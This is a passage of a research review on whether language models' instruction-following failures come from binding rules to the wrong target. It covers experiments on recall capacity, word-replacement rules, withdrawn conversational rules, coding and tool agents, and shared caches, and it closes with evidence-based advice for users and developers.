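Here r is the probability that the model retrieves every binding it needs, e₁ is how often it breaks the instruction when retrieval succeeds, and e₀ is how often it breaks it when retrieval fails. If r is 0.9, e₁ is 0.2 and e₀ is 0.8, the model breaks the instruction 26% of the time. Perfect retrieval would only reduce this to 20%, if e₁ stayed the same. The paper didn't measure these rates, so researchers would have to measure them before they could use the formula to estimate how much binding matters in practice.

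### How many pairings a model can hold

For the third step, the same paper measured how recall declines as a prompt gets more crowded. It used the same kind of prompt as Ravulapalli and colleagues, with nouns paired with one-word tasks. The main measure, K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, it grew with the number of parameters N roughly as

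K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

where c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore raised K₅₀ by a factor of about 1.8.

A coarser measurement included models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their halfway points ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most the test could record. Larger models didn't always do better, since the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Training to follow instructions made no visible difference in OLMo-2-7B, whose halfway point was 16 before the training and after each stage. In eight models with eight pairs to remember, adding 256 tokens of unrelated text lowered median recall from 54% to 20%.

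A halfway point is far from a safe working limit, especially if a task requires several bindings at once. As in the counting example, a model that gets each of ten items right 95% of the time gets all ten right 60% of the time if its errors are independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often the errors occur together.

The paper gives less support to the idea that similar items cause errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict individual errors in seven models. A pair's place in the list helped, but the overlap between the nouns' internal vectors added almost nothing, though the nouns weren't chosen to be confusable. Wrong answers also weren't especially likely to come from neighbouring pairs, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found such near misses in lists of twenty. The filler text makes the two experiments hard to compare.

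### Telling misbinding from other errors

Suppose a report has three sections, called Costs, Staff and Risks. The instructions are to write Costs in French, to write Staff as a numbered list, and to keep Risks under 50 words. A model can get this wrong in several ways:

| Error | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | Staff is in French and Costs isn't | The model follows each rule when it is the only one, but puts the French in the wrong section when all three are present |
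| Omission | No section is in French | The model writes Costs in French when this is the only rule |
| Conflict between rules | Costs is in English because another rule says to quote an English contract word for word | Removing the other rule restores the French |
| Inability | Risks has 70 words because the model can't keep to a word limit | The model fails even when this is the only rule |

A swap test shows whether the output depends on which instruction is paired with which section. We start with a prompt to write Costs in French and Staff as a numbered list, then swap the two section names and change nothing else. If the French moves to Staff, the model is using the pairing in the text. If it stays in Costs, the model is relying on something else, such as the order of the rules or a tendency to write staff sections as lists.

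A model could pass a single swap by luck, so it is better to try all six ways of assigning the three rules to the three sections, keeping the rules in the same order. A model that always applies the first rule to the first section, and so on, will get every rule right in one arrangement and a third of the rules right overall. A model that carries out all three rules but assigns them at random will also get about a third right. Their errors differ because the first model always produces the same layout.

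This test doesn't show how the model represents the pairing. For that, Ravulapalli and Chadha propose an internal version but don't run it. Researchers would patch the vector that stores one entity's address or value and check that only the predicted answer changes.

### Rules for replacing words

The most direct count of rules applied to the wrong target comes from an artificial task in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026). GPT-4o mini was given a text of random words and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. It had to copy the text with the replacements made, and a program checked the result. Across 2,958 requests, the model could handle about 37 to 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, or 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

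In most of these failures, the model had lost its place in the text, for instance by skipping or repeating lines or stopping early. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, therefore reanalysed the results by matching each answer to the correct text word by word. At most 16% of the original failures were wrong replacements made where the model had kept its place.

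Where GPT-4o mini kept its place, it made 94.6% of the required replacements correctly. In 14% of the cases where it failed to apply a rule, it applied a different one. That would be about 4,000 cases in this data set, or less than 1% of the words that needed replacing. More often, the model replaced a word that no rule covered with a rule's new word, which Kutomanov calls a misfire. This happened to 0.66% of the words that should have stayed the same, or about 33,000 cases.

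Both errors put a rule's output in the wrong place, as the fourth step of the argument predicts. But confusion between rules can't explain all the misfires, because some occurred when the prompt had only one rule. In all seven models tested, misfires became more frequent as more of the text needed replacing. Weaker bindings could explain this increase, but so could the model becoming more likely to replace words as it writes.

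| Model | Number of rules at which half the replacements are wrong | Increase in the odds of a misfire, from the fewest replacements to every word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 | 19 times |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 31 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 2 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | 17,479 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | 325 times |
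| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | 1,933 times |

The capacities in this table count only words where the model kept its place. They use a 50% threshold because estimates at 95% depend heavily on how much the difficulty varies from prompt to prompt. By this analysis, GPT-4o mini gets only half the replacements right at about 36 rules, so the October figure isn't a reliable working limit. Most of the seven models are their developers' smaller ones.

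In all seven, later rules were less likely to be carried out correctly. If models retrieved rules by position alone, accuracy would drop in the middle of the list and recover at the end. But a model can find these rules by searching for the word to be replaced, so this isn't a clean test of positional retrieval.

A test can't detect misbinding when its rules all apply to the same target. One benchmark asks models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. Each instruction applies to the report as a whole, so the model can't apply one to the wrong target. According to Kutomanov's review in *Instruction Capacity*, the best of 20 models followed 68% of the instructions when given 500, and most errors were omissions when there were many instructions.

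### Rules that change during a conversation

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tested what happens when users add, change and withdraw rules. They ran 240 scripted conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, with at most three rules in force at a time. The model obeyed 79% of the active rules overall, but the rate fell from 88.7% on the first turn to 65.3% by the eighth. On 11% of the turns after an edit, it followed a rule that the user had withdrawn.

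These errors resemble a failure to track changed facts, because the old rule is still in the text, but they aren't wrong-target errors, since the rules covered the whole reply (for example, "use only capital letters"). Poor tracking also can't explain them all. Varshney and Yadav trained the model to write out the active and withdrawn rules before each reply. On conversations similar to its training data, it got the full list exactly right on 92% of turns. Yet its rate of carrying out withdrawn rules rose from 11% before training to 26% after.

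A further stage of training taught the model to prefer replies that left out withdrawn rules. The rate then fell to 4%, although the lists were slightly less accurate than before, at 89%. The model had improved at acting on its record but not at keeping it, which corresponds to a lower e₁ and about the same r in the formula for violations. The training also lowered the model's score on a general test of single-turn instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%.

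### Coding agents

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can follow many requirements over a long task. It used 358 programming tasks based on real software projects, with requirements such as editing only certain files or reproducing a bug before fixing it. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but met every requirement on only 19.0% of the tasks. The 19.0% figure somewhat understates the agent's performance, because it counts a low-priority requirement as failed even if the agent was right to sacrifice it.

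A language model then sorted 20,726 failures by their apparent cause. These came from seven other models, each run in two agent programs.

| Apparent cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the requirement | 38.2% |
| It gave the requirement too little priority | 21.9% |
| It met the requirement only in part | 14.5% |
| It misunderstood the requirement | 13.3% |
| The agent program interfered | 6.9% |
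| The model wasn't capable enough | 5.2% |

No category covers a rule applied to the wrong target. If an agent added a required test to the wrong module, the failure might count as a misunderstanding or an unnoticed requirement. The labels are also guesses based on the text of the requirement and an automated judge's reasoning, so they don't show what the agent noticed.

The result closest to binding is that agents followed 46.7% of requirements to do one thing before another, compared with 58.1% of requirements to do two things together. They often did both actions but in the wrong order, which means they attached the right actions to the wrong places in the sequence. However, these failures tended to be labelled as requirements that the agents had not noticed or had only partly met. The judge also agreed less with human engineers on ordering and priority than on other items.

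### The right tool on the wrong target

An agent that can send emails or edit records may choose the right action but apply it to the wrong person or file. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B, on 60 tasks. The models never chose the wrong tool, but under the four methods that required them to act immediately, they acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs.

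The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks, as the results for the simplest method show:

| Kind of task | Wrong target |
|---|---|
| Only one plausible target | 0% |
| Nearly identical records | 0% |
| Several versions of a document | 0% |
| Similar customer accounts | 0% |
| People or things with similar names | 20% |
| The same name in several systems | 20% |
| The target depends on a date or on which event is meant | 100% |
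| The request doesn't identify a single target | 100% |

The reported rates imply that the last two rows account for 65 of this method's 78 errors. In the last row, any action counted as an error because the request had no right answer. The date-related tasks typically failed because the models rescheduled a different event for the same product launch. All five models made these errors every time under this method, which suggests that they interpreted an unclear request the same way more than that their binding was unreliable.

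Nearly identical records caused no errors, which also counts against a simple version of the third step. Some of the errors with similar names may be misbindings, but the experiment can't distinguish a model that mixed up two people from one that misunderstood whom the user meant.

### Taking another model's assignment

One kind of ownership error is clearly a misbinding. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a model private cards for choosing a delivery service. One card might list speed as the priority and the other reliability. Xu then let one copy attend to the other's cache, which holds the keys and values already computed for that copy's text. This cache occupied the same token positions as the receiving copy's own text.

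When asked which priority it had been assigned, the receiving copy gave its partner's in 49.3% of answers for Qwen3-4B and 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so without the link. The partner's card named its owner, but this hardly reduced these errors. When Xu exchanged the two copies' priorities, the answer still tended to be the same priority as before. The models therefore failed the swap test, because their answers depended on the content of the priority rather than on which copy it belonged to.

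This experiment provides little evidence about ordinary prompts, because neither model made the error when the partner sent a signed text message instead of a cache. The position of the cache clearly matters, since moving it in front of the receiving copy's text reduced the error rate to 5% in Qwen, though only to 43% in Llama. Neither model became better at naming its partner's priority after the move, so the lower error rates don't mean that the models had learned whose priority was whose. The result is a warning for systems in which models share caches, because a model can use its partner's information correctly and still mistake its partner's goals for its own.

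### Explanations that don't involve binding

Models also break very simple rules with an unambiguous target. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to complete phrases with one word while avoiding the most obvious answer. A prompt might ask for the capital of France but forbid the word "Paris". The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to use the forbidden word anyway, and in 44% when it had a strong tendency to use it.

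Among the prompts with the strongest tendency to produce the forbidden word, the instruction lowered that word's probability by 0.90 when the model obeyed, but by only 0.19 when it didn't. The difference appeared in layers 22 to 27 of the model's 28 layers. Patching showed that these late layers carry the instruction's effect and that early layers don't contribute to it. The model attended to the instruction about equally in both cases. In this mechanistic account, the instruction fails because of weak suppression, not misbinding.

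Adding instructions can also make a model worse at the task itself. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model had already solved. They added five constraints that the model's own solution already met, such as limits on length or method, and asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its problems again, while GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of its programming problems. Attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers, but this doesn't show that it caused the failures.

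Some of the loss comes from asking again. When the researchers made the maths problems longer without adding constraints, Qwen2.5-7B solved 92.7% of them again, compared with 86.5% when they added constraints. Adding requirements also doesn't always cause a loss. In ANCHOR, it raised the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

### Has anyone traced an instruction failure to binding?

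The studies by Kutomanov, Varshney and Yadav, Zhu and colleagues, and Babu and Indukuri examined only models' behavior, so they couldn't trace any failure to a binding mechanism. Xu intervened inside the models, but through an artificial link. Internal experiments on binding, such as Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags, don't require the model to carry out a rule.

Researchers could test the link between binding and instruction following by swapping the internal tags of Costs and Staff in the three-section report. If the model then wrote Staff in French, binding would be part of how it follows the instruction. Researchers would still need to find prompts that the model naturally gets wrong, and show that the tags were already confused and that correcting them fixes the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest a simpler experiment that needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers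 would give a retrieval aid to a random half of the prompts, then score separately whether the model recalls the right pairings and whether it follows the instruction. If recall improves but instruction following doesn't, poor retrieval wasn't the main problem.

There are few results for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 still missed almost a third of the individual requirements in ANCHOR, but that test can't show whether a model applied a requirement to the wrong target. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the sentences in which two people share one object, so difficulties in older models may not carry over to newer ones. Neither result covers the leading models of late 2026.

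### What users and developers can do

The evidence for restating the current rules is direct but narrow. Varshney and Yadav had a program keep track of the rules and add a list of them to every request. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 300 conversations, some with kinds of rule that didn't appear in the other experiments' training data:

| What the model receives | Active rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules carried out |
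|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 80% | 13% |
| The conversation and a list of current rules | 88% | 15% |
| The same list, plus the withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 87% | 38% |

A list of current rules helped the model recall them but didn't stop it from following old ones. Mentioning the withdrawn rules made the results much worse, even when they were clearly labeled. This fits Rana's finding that naming a forbidden word sometimes makes a model more likely to use it. A list should therefore contain only the rules that still apply. Kutomanov's review in *Instruction Capacity* cites an earlier test on questions about images, in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

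The record should come from a program or a person, at least for small models. When Varshney and Yadav had the untrained Llama-3.1-8B write its own record before each reply, the share of active rules it followed fell from 79% to 59%. Only 0.3% of its records were completely correct. Stronger models may do better, but this experiment didn't test them.

Naming the target beside each rule and avoiding shared objects is sensible, but the evidence is indirect. Sentences with the form of "Maria approves and Tom archives invoices" confused most of the models in Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment, while most handled the form of "Maria approves invoices. Tom archives invoices." almost perfectly. That experiment tested recall of facts, not obedience to rules. The clearer wording adds only a few words, so it is worth using even if the benefit is small.

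Confirming the target before acting has stronger support, but it can make an agent much less useful. In Babu and Indukuri's test, agents that could ask or decline when the target was uncertain made no wrong-target errors. But they completed only 26% to 32% of tasks, compared with about 74% for agents that acted immediately, so they must have asked or declined on many tasks they would have got right. The test counted a question to the user as an incomplete task, but a real user could answer and the agent could then continue. Checking first makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message.
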